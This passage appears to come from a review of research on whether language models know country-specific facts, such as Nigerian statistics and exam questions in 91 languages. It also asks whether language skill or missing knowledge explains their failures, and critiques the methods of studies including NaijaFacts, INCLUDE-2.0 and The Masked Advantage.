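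Performance drops least in Pidgin, although it has only about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, the fewest of the four languages. A model can understand much of Pidgin through English. Among the other three languages, models do better in those with more text available, and they do worst in Yorùbá.

The averages hide large differences between models, and whether language or knowledge is the bigger problem depends partly on the model. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 answered British and American questions almost as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, so their difficulty with Nigerian questions came almost entirely from missing knowledge. In English, they scored 28% on questions about Nigeria, while the three strongest models (these two and Grok 4.6) scored 66–79% on questions about the UK and the US. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost 28 to 32 points, about two-thirds of their English accuracy, when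 the British and American questions were in Nigerian languages. They lost roughly as much when the questions were in English but about Nigeria.

Training on Nigerian languages did not supply the missing facts. N-ATLaS scored 15% on questions about Nigeria in English, 12% in Hausa and 6% in Igbo, although its developers had trained it on about as much Igbo material as Hausa. Each language had 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but neither adapted model came near the scores of the strongest general models.

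### Questions in Yorùbá, answers in English

Afolabi and colleagues tested whether the models knew the Nigerian figures but could not express them in the language of the question. They kept the questions in Nigerian languages but changed one word of the instructions so that the models had to answer in English. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 points for Yorùbá and 0.5 for Pidgin, and fell by 0.2 for Igbo and 0.9 for Hausa.

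Models sometimes fail on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá even though they know it. In the researchers' own table, the models scored 20.1% in English and 11.2% in Yorùbá, but they would have done just as badly in English if every failure in Yorùbá came from a missing fact. This contradicts the researchers' inference that a model which fails on a fact in Yorùbá "does not know the fact". Letting the models answer the Yorùbá questions in English closed only about a fifth of the gap. The models must have lost the other 7 points before they worded an answer, because they misunderstood the question or could not retrieve the fact from it.

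One question asks for the age range of the women interviewed in Nigeria's 2024 survey, which is 15 to 49. All eight models got it right in English, seven in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yorùbá. So four models could produce the answer, which is just two numbers, but not when asked in Yorùbá.

The test was also unlikely to find much trouble with wording. All but eleven of the Nigerian answers are numeric, and the digits are the same in Yorùbá as in English. A model has more chances to go wrong when it has to produce the Hindi name of an Indian state. The researchers also ran the test only on the Nigerian questions, where at most 9 points could be recovered, compared with more than 20 on the British and American questions.

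### Is a fact missing if the model gets it wrong in English?

The models answered four-fifths of the Nigerian questions wrong even in English. They may have lacked the facts, but Calderon and colleagues found that models can also store rare facts and struggle to recall them. In their test, rarity hurt Gemini 3 Pro's recall much more than its storage. The model had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages tested, compared with 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it could recall 63% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 85% of those from the most-visited pages.

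The models may likewise have stored some Nigerian statistics that they can't recall. This is unlikely to be true of most of them, because a percentage on one page of a survey report probably appears in far fewer documents than a fact in even an obscure Wikipedia article. Researchers could check by running Calderon and colleagues' storage test on passages from the report. Until they do, the 30-point knowledge effect measures how much less the models can say about Nigeria in English, and it probably also measures how much less they have stored.

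### One survey report and three census questions

The 100 Nigerian questions also cover a narrow range of material. Eighty-one have answers taken from a single source, the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey, and the models answered only 8.6% of these correctly across all five languages. Eleven others are about the statistical system, such as what the abbreviation NPC stands for (the National Population Commission), and the models got 59.8% of those right. Those eleven accounted for over two-fifths of all the correct answers about Nigeria.

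The survey's final report came out in 2025, perhaps too late for some of the models to have learned much from it. Afolabi and colleagues reply that the models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census, where they answered 9.2% of questions correctly. But that figure comes from three questions, with 11 correct answers out of 120. Asking the same 81 questions about an earlier edition of the survey would be a much stronger check.

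Some of the British and American questions may also be easier to guess. Eight of the British answers and nine of the American ones come from international data on water and sanitation. A model can guess that nearly everyone in a rich country has access, but for Nigeria it needs the actual figure. Easier guessing could account for at most 8 or 9 of the 30 points, so a large knowledge effect would remain, but its exact size is uncertain.

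### Capitals and fertility rates in 54 countries

To see whether Nigeria was unusual, the researchers wrote 118 to 125 English questions about each of Africa's 54 countries. Claude Opus 5 answered them and again marked its own answers. The statistics came from the World Bank and an international survey programme, so the result doesn't depend on one report.

| Kind of question | Number of questions | Correct |
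|---|---:|---:|
| Politics | 642 | 97.7% |
| Culture | 689 | 95.8% |
| Official statistics | 5,358 | 26.0% |

Overall accuracy ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco, with Nigeria at 36.0%. The politics and culture questions cover topics such as capitals, leaders and landmarks, much like the region-anchored facts in XNationQA. If the quiz had included only these questions, the model would seem to know Africa extremely well. India's high score in XNationQA could hide a similar weakness.

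Afolabi and colleagues think the statistics are hard for models because they are in tables in PDF reports, while models learn mostly from prose. They have not tested this, but suggest adding such tables to the training text to see whether scores rise. Tables alone cannot explain why the models do better on the UK and the US, whose statistical offices also publish tables. Perhaps journalists and textbook writers repeat British and American figures in sentences more often, but that is a guess.

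### Everyday culture in fifteen African languages

Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Afri-MCQA*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that weak language limits models more than missing facts do. They hired native speakers in 12 African countries to write roughly 7,500 question-answer pairs about photographs of everyday life, in English and 15 African languages. Models received the photograph and the name of the country, and either chose among four options or gave an open-ended answer.

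The researchers measured language skill separately with two existing tests in the same languages. One tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and the other consists of general-knowledge exam questions. The table gives accuracy in English, then in the African languages, for three of the models. The culture column gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Sentence reasoning | General knowledge | Everyday culture |
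|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7 → 76.3 | 94.0 → 83.5 | 78.7 → 76.3 |
| Gemma 3n (4B) | 78.3 → 51.2 | 62.2 → 37.6 | 55.2 → 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 81.1 → 34.3 | 73.8 → 36.1 | 49.8 → 31.3 |

Tonja and colleagues measure how far scores drop from English to an African language. They call the drop in sentence reasoning and general knowledge a language gap and the drop on everyday culture a knowledge gap. Because the language gap is larger, they conclude that language is the main limitation. But both gaps come from changing the language, so both are language effects. The study has no comparison country, so it cannot measure a knowledge effect.

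The drop on culture is smaller partly because the models' scores started lower, as with the Nigerian statistics. Qwen fell to near chance on both sentence reasoning, which has three possible answers, and culture, which has four. It fell further on sentence reasoning because it started at 81% instead of 50%. If weak language caused most of the failures on culture, a model should do worst on culture in the languages where it did worst on the other two tests. The researchers found that the correlations between culture scores and scores on the other tests were generally weak and not statistically significant, and they allow that missing cultural and visual knowledge may matter too.

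Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 2.4 points on culture questions when the language changed. On the Yorùbá speakers' questions it scored 83.0% in English and 81.3% in Yorùbá, and for Hausa and Igbo the difference was under a point. On free-answer questions it got about 38% right in either language, so language is very unlikely to be what held it back. The small open models lost much more. Gemma 3n fell from 24% to 7% on the free-answer questions.

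The kind of fact explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Afolabi and colleagues argue that people write about everyday culture often enough for models to learn it, so weak language skills can keep a model from using what it knows, whereas models lack most Nigerian statistics in any language. Gemini's 38% suggests that models know everyday culture less well than this implies. The photographs and answer options also help a model that only half understands the question, which would make the language effect look smaller. The results are still compatible, because language matters most when a weak model is asked about something it knows, and least for a strong model or a fact that no model has learned.

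### Why models know some countries better than others

Nigeria's low score fits a wider pattern. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics about each of some 200 countries. They measured the error as

|*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the model's figure and *b* the true one, so 0 is exact and values near 1 are far off. The average error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. Thirteen of the 15 countries with the lowest errors were European.

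The measure is somewhat biased against poor countries. If a country emits 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the model answers 0.1, the error is 0.5, but being off by the same amount on a figure of 8 tonnes gives an error of about 0.01. Access to electricity is also easy to guess for rich countries. But the regions ranked in much the same order on most of the 11 statistics, so these two effects probably don't explain the whole gap.

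A country's size explained little of the error, which had a correlation of −0.14 with population and −0.19 with total GDP, compared with −0.40 with output per worker. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, found a clearer link with GDP, as well as with human development. Wealth may matter because people write more online about rich countries. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the availability of training text plays a large role.

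Other research supports a role for the amount of text, without testing it on facts about countries. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. They could predict the quality of the answers fairly well from

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

where *P* is the number of weights in the model, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other three symbols are constants fitted to the data. The two quantities explained 60% of the variation across 16 models. Ten times as many works on a topic raised quality by only about 0.08.

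In the Nigerian study, Afolabi and colleagues conclude that online prominence cannot explain Nigeria's 30-point deficit, because the models' scores for the US and the UK were within a point of each other even though the US is far more prominent online. But if country statistics followed the same slow rise as scholarly references, even three times as much text about the US would add only about 4 points, which 100 questions could easily miss. By the same reasoning, a 30-point gap would require thousands of times as much text about the UK as about Nigeria. How often the particular figures appear probably matters more than how often people mention the country.

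Even for the United States, how well a model answers depends on the form of the fact. Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2025), in *LocalBench*, tested models in English on 526 American counties. Without web search, the best model correctly answered 52.5% of the questions based on local news and Reddit discussions, but only 12.8% of the numerical ones, where an answer had to be within 2% of the true figure. The paper's headline figures, 56.8% and 15.5%, are for models with web search. Gao and colleagues attribute the low numerical scores to the design of current models, which they consider poorly suited to numbers about places. A simpler possibility is that few documents repeat a county's statistics. Yet search raised GPT-4.1's numerical score only from 6.2% to 15.5%, so missing knowledge may not be the only difficulty.

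Models can get numbers right, since the strongest ones answered most of the British and American questions in the Nigerian study. A place's fame seems to make up for the difficulty of recalling a number. Models do well on the national statistics of a famous country and the capital of a little-known one, but badly on the statistics of a little-known country or an American county.

These influences partly explain why India and China outscored Germany and Spain in XNationQA. Tanwar and colleagues asked about widely documented facts, and much of what Indians publish is in English, the main training language. Publishing in English cannot explain China's score, but China may be prominent in English text. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted 441 million mentions of China in the training text of OLMo 2, an open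 model, against 211.5 million of France and 6.8 million of Luxembourg. However, frequent mentions of a country do not necessarily include facts about its national parks, so these counts do not show that English documents cover Chinese parks better than German ones.

Asia has no such lead in other tests. Models did worst on African and Asian content in *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, and East Asia and the Pacific was often among the regions with the highest errors in the World Bank questions. Those regions include many countries less famous than India, China or Japan, so the results don't directly contradict XNationQA, but they make it unlikely that models know Asia better than Europe in general. India and China may lead only on famous facts, and some of their lead may come from XNationQA's uneven lists. Researchers could measure how much by counting how often each park and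 monument appears in the training text and comparing the counts with accuracy in English.

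## Are a country's facts easier to reach in English or in the country's own language?

Most models are strongest in English, which is a reason to ask about any country in English. But people write about a country's food, schools and laws mostly in its own language, so a question in that language may be closer to the text a model learned from. Until 2026, researchers who compared the two got conflicting results.

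### Earlier studies disagreed

Yin, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *GeoMLAMA*, tested eleven multilingual models on sentences with a missing word, such as one about the colour of the dress in traditional Chinese weddings. The sentences concerned the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya, and each appeared in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili. Iran was the only country whose own language most often gave the best results. For China and India, English was most often the best. Yin and colleagues suggest that people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows, so Chinese writers have little reason to mention that rice is a staple food in China. However, the models mostly scored only 2 to 15 points above chance. All eleven also did best on American customs in Persian, which looks more like a quirk of the Persian sentences than a sign that Persian text describes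 America especially well.

In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that whether models do better in English or the local language depends on the local language. They compared 16 models' answers to 500 questions about everyday life, such as what preschool children eat as a snack, with those of native speakers from 16 countries and regions. Models did better in Spanish and Chinese than in English on questions about Spain and China, but better in English on questions about places where people speak Azerbaijani, Sundanese or Amharic. Myung and colleagues conclude that the local language helps only if a model is proficient enough in it.

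Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, extended these questions and tested eight models. On average, the models scored 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions about China, and 15.7 points higher in Indonesian than in English on questions about Indonesia. On questions about Iran, they scored about a point lower in Persian than in English. Stronger general performance in Indonesian cannot explain the Indonesian gap, since Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 52.4% in Indonesian and 64.4% in English on a standard test of general knowledge.

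Ying and colleagues reused the BLEnD questions, so their result does not independently support the earlier one. Both studies also counted an answer as correct only if it matched one a native speaker had given. For most countries the accepted English answers were translations, so a model answering in English could be marked wrong for using a different word for the same thing, such as a snack.

Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, asked five small and mid-sized models for advice in six languages on 20 topics such as health and business, without mentioning a country. Another model graded the replies, which were best in English and consistently worse in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew. The grader could also usually match a reply to the culture of the query language, even after the reply was translated into English. A Hindi question may therefore prompt a model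 to use facts about India that it would not have used in English. On a translated quiz about cultural facts, accuracy on each country varied with the query language, but Jain and Chopra gave the quiz to only one model, Qwen3-14B.

### Exam questions in 91 languages

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *INCLUDE-2.0*. They collected more than 220,000 four-option questions from school and university exams, professional certificates and local licences such as driving tests. The questions come from 86 countries and were originally in 91 languages, including 32 African and 14 Indian ones. GPT-5.5 translated all the questions into English and sorted them into four kinds.

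| Kind of question | What the answer depends on | Example of a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | No place or culture | A law of physics |
| Region-conditional | The rules or conventions of a particular country | The voting age |
| Region-anchored | A fixed fact about a place, widely documented, including in English | A major war |
| Region-embedded | A fixed fact about a place, recorded mainly in local-language or specialised sources | A traditional instrument |

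GPT-5.5 had to judge whether English reference works cover a fact, and the researchers had no independent measure of coverage to check this against. Two experts relabelled 100 questions and agreed on 76. GPT-5.5's label matched theirs on about 90% of those. The labels are therefore reasonably reliable, but some questions near the boundary between anchored and embedded could fit either label.

Four commercial models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7) scored on average 14.5 points lower on region-embedded facts than on region-anchored ones when tested in the original languages, and about 21 points lower when tested in English.

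### Stronger models did better in the original language

Romanou and colleagues call the four commercial models frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable available. They also tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over languages, of the frontier models and three of the open-weight models on all regional questions (conditional, anchored and embedded).

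| Model | Original language | English | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 69.2% | +9.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.8% | 69.6% | +7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.9% | 68.0% | +4.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.9% | 63.6% | +4.3 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 64.9% | 61.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 53.6% | 56.6% | −3.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32.9% | 43.9% | −11.0 |

All four frontier models did better in the original language, while 18 of the 20 open-weight models did better in English. The two exceptions, Gemma 3-27B and Gemma 4-31B, both come from Google. A few of the 18 did almost equally well in both languages, such as Qwen 3.5-27B, which scored only 0.2 points higher in English.

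For each model and language, the researchers then counted the questions that the model answered correctly in only one of the two versions, and tested whether the split was too uneven to be chance. Of 355 combinations of a frontier model and a language, 208 significantly favoured the original language, 2 favoured English, and 145 showed no significant difference. Of 1,800 combinations with open-weight models, 674 favoured English and 181 favoured the original language.

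An average over languages can hide very poor results in some of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest overall score, but on the questions in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia, it answered only 23% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Results can also differ between places that share a language. Averaged over models, accuracy on regional questions from mainland China was 3.6 points higher in Chinese than in English, but on those from Hong Kong it was 1.2 points lower.

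### Questions that models miss in both languages

If models fail on a fact in both languages, switching languages will not help. Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if the models as a group did no better than chance on it in either version. Of the anchored and embedded questions, 13.6% were knowledge-dark. The share was 34.2% for Ghana and 30.0% for Nigeria, each with thousands of questions. It was above 30% for Qatar, Israel and Hungary, but each had fewer than 260 questions.

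The researchers consider these facts the most likely to be missing from the models altogether. That fits the low Nigerian scores in NaijaFacts, but other explanations are possible. Models scored significantly below chance on about half of the knowledge-dark questions for Ghana, which suggests that many chose the same wrong option, perhaps because of a common misconception, a mistranslation or an error in the answer key.

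The English version is also a less reliable check of factual knowledge for Ghana and Nigeria than for most countries. Their questions are in languages such as Dagbani, Ga, Tangale and Jju, which have little training text. If GPT-5.5 misunderstood a Tangale question while translating it, other models would probably fail on both versions even if they knew the fact. The exams also differ in difficulty and subject from country to country, and Romanou and colleagues warn against using the scores to compare what models know about different countries. The concentration of failures in Ghana and Nigeria is good evidence that models perform poorly on those countries' questions, but the percentages do not directly measure missing facts.

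### Separating general language skill from access to local facts

Comparing a model's raw scores in two languages cannot show why it does better in one. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of mathematics questions in English and 70% in Hindi, and 60% of questions about India in English and 58% in Hindi. The model scores higher in English on both subjects, but the gap is 10 points on mathematics and only 2 on India.

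The difference in differences is the gap between the two languages on local questions minus the same gap on region-agnostic questions. Here it is −2 − (−10) = +8 points. Mathematics does not depend on knowing about India, so the 10-point loss is an estimate of how much the model struggles with Hindi in general. If Hindi is just as much of a handicap on the Indian questions, something else has made up 8 points. The model may, for example, retrieve some facts about India more easily when asked in Hindi.

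Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, applied this method to 79 models and 13 languages. They define three gaps:

GlobalGap = θ(agnostic questions, local language) − θ(agnostic questions, English)

LocalGap = θ(local questions, local language) − θ(local questions, English)

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

The symbol θ stands for the model's estimated ability on a set of questions in one language. A positive KnowledgeGap means the model does better on local questions in the local language than its general skill in that language would predict.

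To estimate ability, the researchers used the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It places the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − *b*))

where *b* is the difficulty of the question. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%, and if ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. Zhang and colleagues assume that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty, so *b* cancels when they compare two languages. In practice, the method mostly converts percentages into log-odds, the logarithm of the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Within each set of questions, estimated ability and raw accuracy had an average correlation of 0.996.

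The agnostic questions came from Global-MMLU, a general-knowledge test translated from English, with 2,058 questions in each language. The local questions came from tests written in the local languages and ranged in number from 73 in Japanese to 1,000 each in Chinese, Hindi and Korean. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the local questions into English. Native speakers graded the translations, and the researchers removed those with mistakes or ambiguities and any questions that required no local knowledge.

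The next table gives the average gaps, with languages grouped by how much text and data are available for them, from least to most.

| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

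On agnostic questions, models did better in English than in any of the local languages. The average GlobalGap was −0.79, equivalent to a drop from 70% in English to about 51% in the local language. On local questions, the local language was ahead mainly in Chinese and French. But the KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the local language usually gives better access to local facts, but that weak proficiency hides this advantage. For four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the advantage was usually visible without any correction.

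### Size, origin and adaptation

Larger models know more, but it is less clear that they handle other languages nearly as well as English. Romanou and colleagues examined this with region-agnostic questions and open-weight models, whose sizes are public. Larger models were more accurate in both English and the original language, but there was no reliable evidence that the gap between the two narrowed. The estimate is so imprecise that it is consistent with a model ten times larger having either no gap or a wider one.

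On local questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the balance shifted towards the local language as models grew. The trend was steep in the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families, gentle in Gemma 3 and almost flat in Qwen 3. The KnowledgeGap grew less steadily, and in Qwen 3.5 it peaked in a model with about 9 billion weights.

A model's country of origin mattered more than the amount of text available in a language. The table compares models on the language of the region where their developer is based.

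| Developers and language | LocalGap, these models | LocalGap, other models | KnowledgeGap, these models | KnowledgeGap, other models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chinese developers, in Chinese | +1.07 | +0.28 | +1.44 | +0.74 |
| UAE developers, in Arabic | +0.82 | −0.12 | +1.25 | +0.65 |
| French developers, in French | +0.70 | +0.38 | +1.05 | +0.75 |

Chinese developers probably train on more text about China, which would give their models more facts to retrieve in Chinese. They may also train on more Chinese exam papers, which would make their models more familiar with this kind of question. The comparisons are based on six Chinese models, two from the UAE and three from France. Two models built for European languages in general did not have a larger KnowledgeGap than the others.

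Zhang and colleagues also tested five models adapted to a single language through further training: two for Greek and one each for Polish, Persian and Arabic. All five did better on local questions in the local language than in English, whereas general models on average did not. Compared with general models, the KnowledgeGap was 0.32 to 0.44 higher for Greek and Polish but 0.16 lower for Persian and Arabic. The researchers infer that adaptation added cultural knowledge to the Greek and Polish models, and mainly improved the Persian and Arabic models' command of the language.

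That inference is uncertain because the adapted model was compared with the average of other models, not with the same model before adaptation. The gap between the two languages can also shrink without any improvement in Greek if further training on Greek makes the model forget some of its English.

### Where the frontier models' advantage lies

Romanou and colleagues published averages that let us calculate a difference in differences separately for anchored and embedded facts. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 72.5% on embedded questions in the original language and 63.4% in English, an advantage of 9.1 points for the original language. On agnostic questions, it scored 78.7% in the original language and 76.0% in English, an advantage of 2.7 points. The difference in differences for embedded facts is therefore 6.4 points.

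| Model | Agnostic | Anchored | Embedded | Anchored minus agnostic | Embedded minus agnostic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +4.7 | +11.9 | −0.9 | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +9.1 | +0.9 | +6.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.8 | +0.1 | +7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +6.2 | +0.1 | +5.2 |

These figures come from simple arithmetic on published averages, with no margins of error, and the mix of subjects and countries differs between the kinds of question. Even so, in all four models the original language has an advantage of 5 to 8 points for region-embedded facts and no special advantage for region-anchored ones.

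One would expect this if models retrieve a fact best in languages where they have often seen it. They can learn about a famous war from English text as well as local text, so they can retrieve facts about it in either language. They have probably seen the name of a village instrument mostly in the local language, and an English question about it may lack the words that would help them retrieve the answer.

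For region-conditional questions, such as those about a country's laws, the same subtraction leaves about 2 points for Gemini and the two GPT models, but 7 for Claude. Claude may apply the wrong country's rules more often when the question is in English, even though the instructions named the country.

### How translation could create an advantage

An accurately translated question may still be harder for a model than the original. The model's training data may have included the original wording from a past exam paper, or the model may not recognise the English name of a local dish. This affects the two studies differently.

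Let *p* be the effect of a model's general skill in the local language compared with English, which is usually negative. Let *a* be any real advantage that the local language has in reaching local facts, and *t* the cost of answering a translated question. In *The Masked Advantage*, the agnostic questions were originally in English and the local questions in the local language, so each set may favour a different language:

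GlobalGap = *p* − *t*

LocalGap = *p* + *a* + *t*

KnowledgeGap = *a* + 2*t*

Translation therefore counts twice in favour of the local language, and the KnowledgeGap would be positive even if *a* were zero. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by removing poor translations, but their graders checked whether the meaning had survived, not how familiar the wording was to a model. They also checked only the local questions and not the agnostic ones.

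INCLUDE-2.0 is better designed in this respect, because all its questions were first written in the local language. If translation lowers scores by *t* on agnostic questions and by *u* on embedded ones, the difference in differences is *a* + *u* − *t*. The two translation effects cancel if they are equal, but they may well differ, since a chemistry question is easier to translate than one about folk customs. GPT-5.5 produced the English versions, and nobody checked all of them.

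Translating the questions into English does seem to lower scores. Three of the four frontier models did better in the original language even on agnostic questions, such as those about physics and mathematics. Local knowledge cannot explain this, and the models are unlikely to be generally better in these 91 languages than in English. More probably, the translations lost some of the questions' meaning, or the models had been trained on some of the original questions.

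Questions about language could be a more serious problem. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in INCLUDE-2.0, with 28,000 questions, about an eighth of the total. A question about which Turkish word is spelled correctly may be impossible to answer once it and its options are in English. If one in ten embedded questions were like this, and translation lowered accuracy on them by 40 points, they would account for 4 of the 5 to 8 points. The paper does not report how the language questions are divided among the four kinds, so researchers should repeat the calculation without them.

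Another check would be to translate the English versions back into the local language and test the models on the result, so that both versions have been through translation. If models still did better in the local language on embedded facts, easier access would be a more convincing explanation.

### Hard questions can look like a local advantage

The subtraction also assumes that weak language skills lower accuracy by the same amount on both sets of questions. Llama 3.1-8B shows how the result can mislead when they don't. On agnostic questions, its accuracy fell from 53.8% in English to 37.5% in the original language, a loss of 16.3 points. On embedded questions, it fell from 35.4% to 29.5%, a loss of 5.9 points. The difference in differences is +10.4 points, larger than for any of the frontier models.

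But Llama's score on the embedded questions had little room to fall, because it was already close to the 25% chance level in English. Its score above chance fell from 28.8 points in English to 12.5 in the original language on agnostic questions, and from 10.4 to 4.5 on embedded ones. It kept 43% of that score in both cases, so there is no sign that the original language made embedded facts easier to reach. The models in NaijaFacts also lost about the same share of their correct answers whichever country the question concerned.

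Using log-odds, as Zhang and colleagues did, doesn't remove this problem. They excluded models that scored below 35% on any set, which avoids the most extreme cases. But suppose a model falls from 80% to 60% on agnostic questions and from 40% to 30% on harder local ones. It loses a quarter of its correct answers on both sets, yet the GlobalGap is −0.98 and the LocalGap is −0.44, giving a KnowledgeGap of +0.54. The study's averages were only slightly higher, at 0.68 to 0.95. If the local questions were harder than the agnostic ones, much of the apparent advantage could come from this effect and from translation.

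Harder questions can shrink a loss in accuracy but cannot turn it into a gain, so something else must explain the positive LocalGaps for Chinese and French and the frontier models' higher accuracy on embedded facts in the original language. Translation could still account for part of this advantage. The claim that almost every model has a hidden local-language advantage is weaker, because many models still did worse on local questions in the local language than in English.

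### Why one published statistic points the other way

Romanou and colleagues calculated their own difference between regional and agnostic questions, but it covers only losses. They took the questions that a model answered correctly in English and found the share, *D*, that it got wrong in the original language. They then calculated

Δ = *D*(regional) − *D*(agnostic)

A positive Δ means that a model loses a larger share of its correct answers on regional questions than on agnostic ones when the language changes from English to the original. Δ was positive for 16 of the 20 open-weight models and highest for Qwen 3-32B, at 5.8 points. For the frontier models it was close to zero, between −1.5 and +0.9.

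Qwen scored lower in the original language than in English, by 3.0 points on regional questions and 7.3 points on agnostic ones. The drop was 4.3 points smaller on regional questions (a difference in differences of +4.3), so regional facts don't appear to be particularly hard for Qwen to reach in the original language.

The two measures give different results because *D* leaves out questions that a model gets right only in the original language. If a model gains ten correct answers and loses ten others when the questions switch from English to the original language, its overall accuracy stays the same, but *D* counts only the ten losses. On regional questions, Qwen answered 15.1% correctly only in English and 12.2% correctly only in the original language. The net gap uses both figures, while *D* leaves out the 12.2%.

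Guessing also raises *D* on harder questions. For example, a model might be able to answer the same 60% of agnostic questions and 40% of regional ones in both languages, and guess at random among four options on the rest. Some of its correct English answers would be lucky guesses, and three-quarters of those would be wrong in the other language. *D* would be about 11% for agnostic questions and 20% for regional ones, so Δ would be about 10 points even though the language makes no difference.

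The one-way measure is still useful for finding facts that a model can give in English but not in a local language. It cannot show which language is better overall, so a positive value is consistent with the frontier models' advantage in the original language.

### Is the local language still the weaker route?

The frontier models in INCLUDE-2.0 are often at least as accurate in a country's own language as in English. The split that Tanwar and colleagues reported in 2025 had made the local language seem worse for retrieving facts. On region-anchored facts, the kind tested in XNationQA, the INCLUDE-2.0 models' accuracy in the original language ranged from 1 point below English to almost 5 above. On region-embedded facts, it was 6 to 12 points higher than in English.

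Some of the reversal comes from the tests themselves, not just from better models, since XNationQA translated its questions from English and INCLUDE-2.0 translated its questions into English. Smaller models still do much better in English. Llama 3.1-8B answered 57.6% of anchored questions correctly in English and 38.4% in the original language.

An English-only test can now underestimate a strong model's knowledge of a country's facts. GPT-5.5 got 37% of the region-embedded questions wrong in English, but 28% wrong in the languages people originally wrote them in.

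## Can a model be good at a language and still not know the country?

A model that knows a country's facts but does badly in its language provides only half the evidence that the two abilities are separate. One general ability could explain both scores if questions in Hindi are harder than questions about India in English, because a middling model would pass the easier test and fail the harder one. This explanation becomes much less plausible if researchers also find models that are fluent in a language but don't know the country's facts.

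Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite failures a double dissociation. In the classic case, according to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production but spares comprehension, while damage to Wernicke's area does the reverse.

The reasoning also works for two language models. Suppose a single ability, *p*, determines both grammar and factual scores, and more of it never lowers either. If model A scores higher than model B on grammar, A must have more *p*. If B scores higher on facts, B must have more *p*. These conclusions contradict each other, so *p* alone cannot explain the scores. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives the formal proof. The proof does not imply that grammar and facts sit in separate parts of a model, since, as *Systemic neuropsychology* points out, networks without separate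 components can also produce double dissociations.

### Measuring grammar without asking for facts

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes formal competence, which is command of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use the language in the world. Functional competence also requires reasoning and factual knowledge. XNationQA's questions test functional competence.

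To test formal competence alone, researchers use pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as these:

- Many details **remain** to be worked out, but we will keep you advised.
- Many details **remains** to be worked out, but we will keep you advised.

The two sentences have the same subject matter, so knowing more about the world gives a model little help in choosing between them. The researchers don't ask the model anything. They compute the probability it gives each sentence by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words, or equivalently by adding their logarithms:

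log *P*(sentence) = Σ log *P*(word | all earlier words)

Both sentences begin with "Many details", so the probability of those words cancels out. Suppose the model then assigns a probability of 2% to "remain" and 0.02% to "remains", and the rest of the sentence is equally likely after either. The grammatical sentence is then 100 times as probable, and the difference in natural logarithms, called the margin, is 4.6. Any margin above zero counts as a correct answer, and random guessing would score 50%.

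The alternative is to show the model both sentences, ask which is grammatical, and have it reply "1" or "2". This also tests whether the model can follow instructions and judge sentences explicitly.

### Grammar in 101 languages

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) compares these methods on 121,305 pairs in 101 languages. It tests six model families in 23 sizes, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, also trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. The table gives average accuracy, measured by probability, for the largest model in each family. The last column gives the share of the base models' accuracy above 50% that was lost after post-training.

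| Web text in the language | Languages | Base | Post-trained | Share lost |
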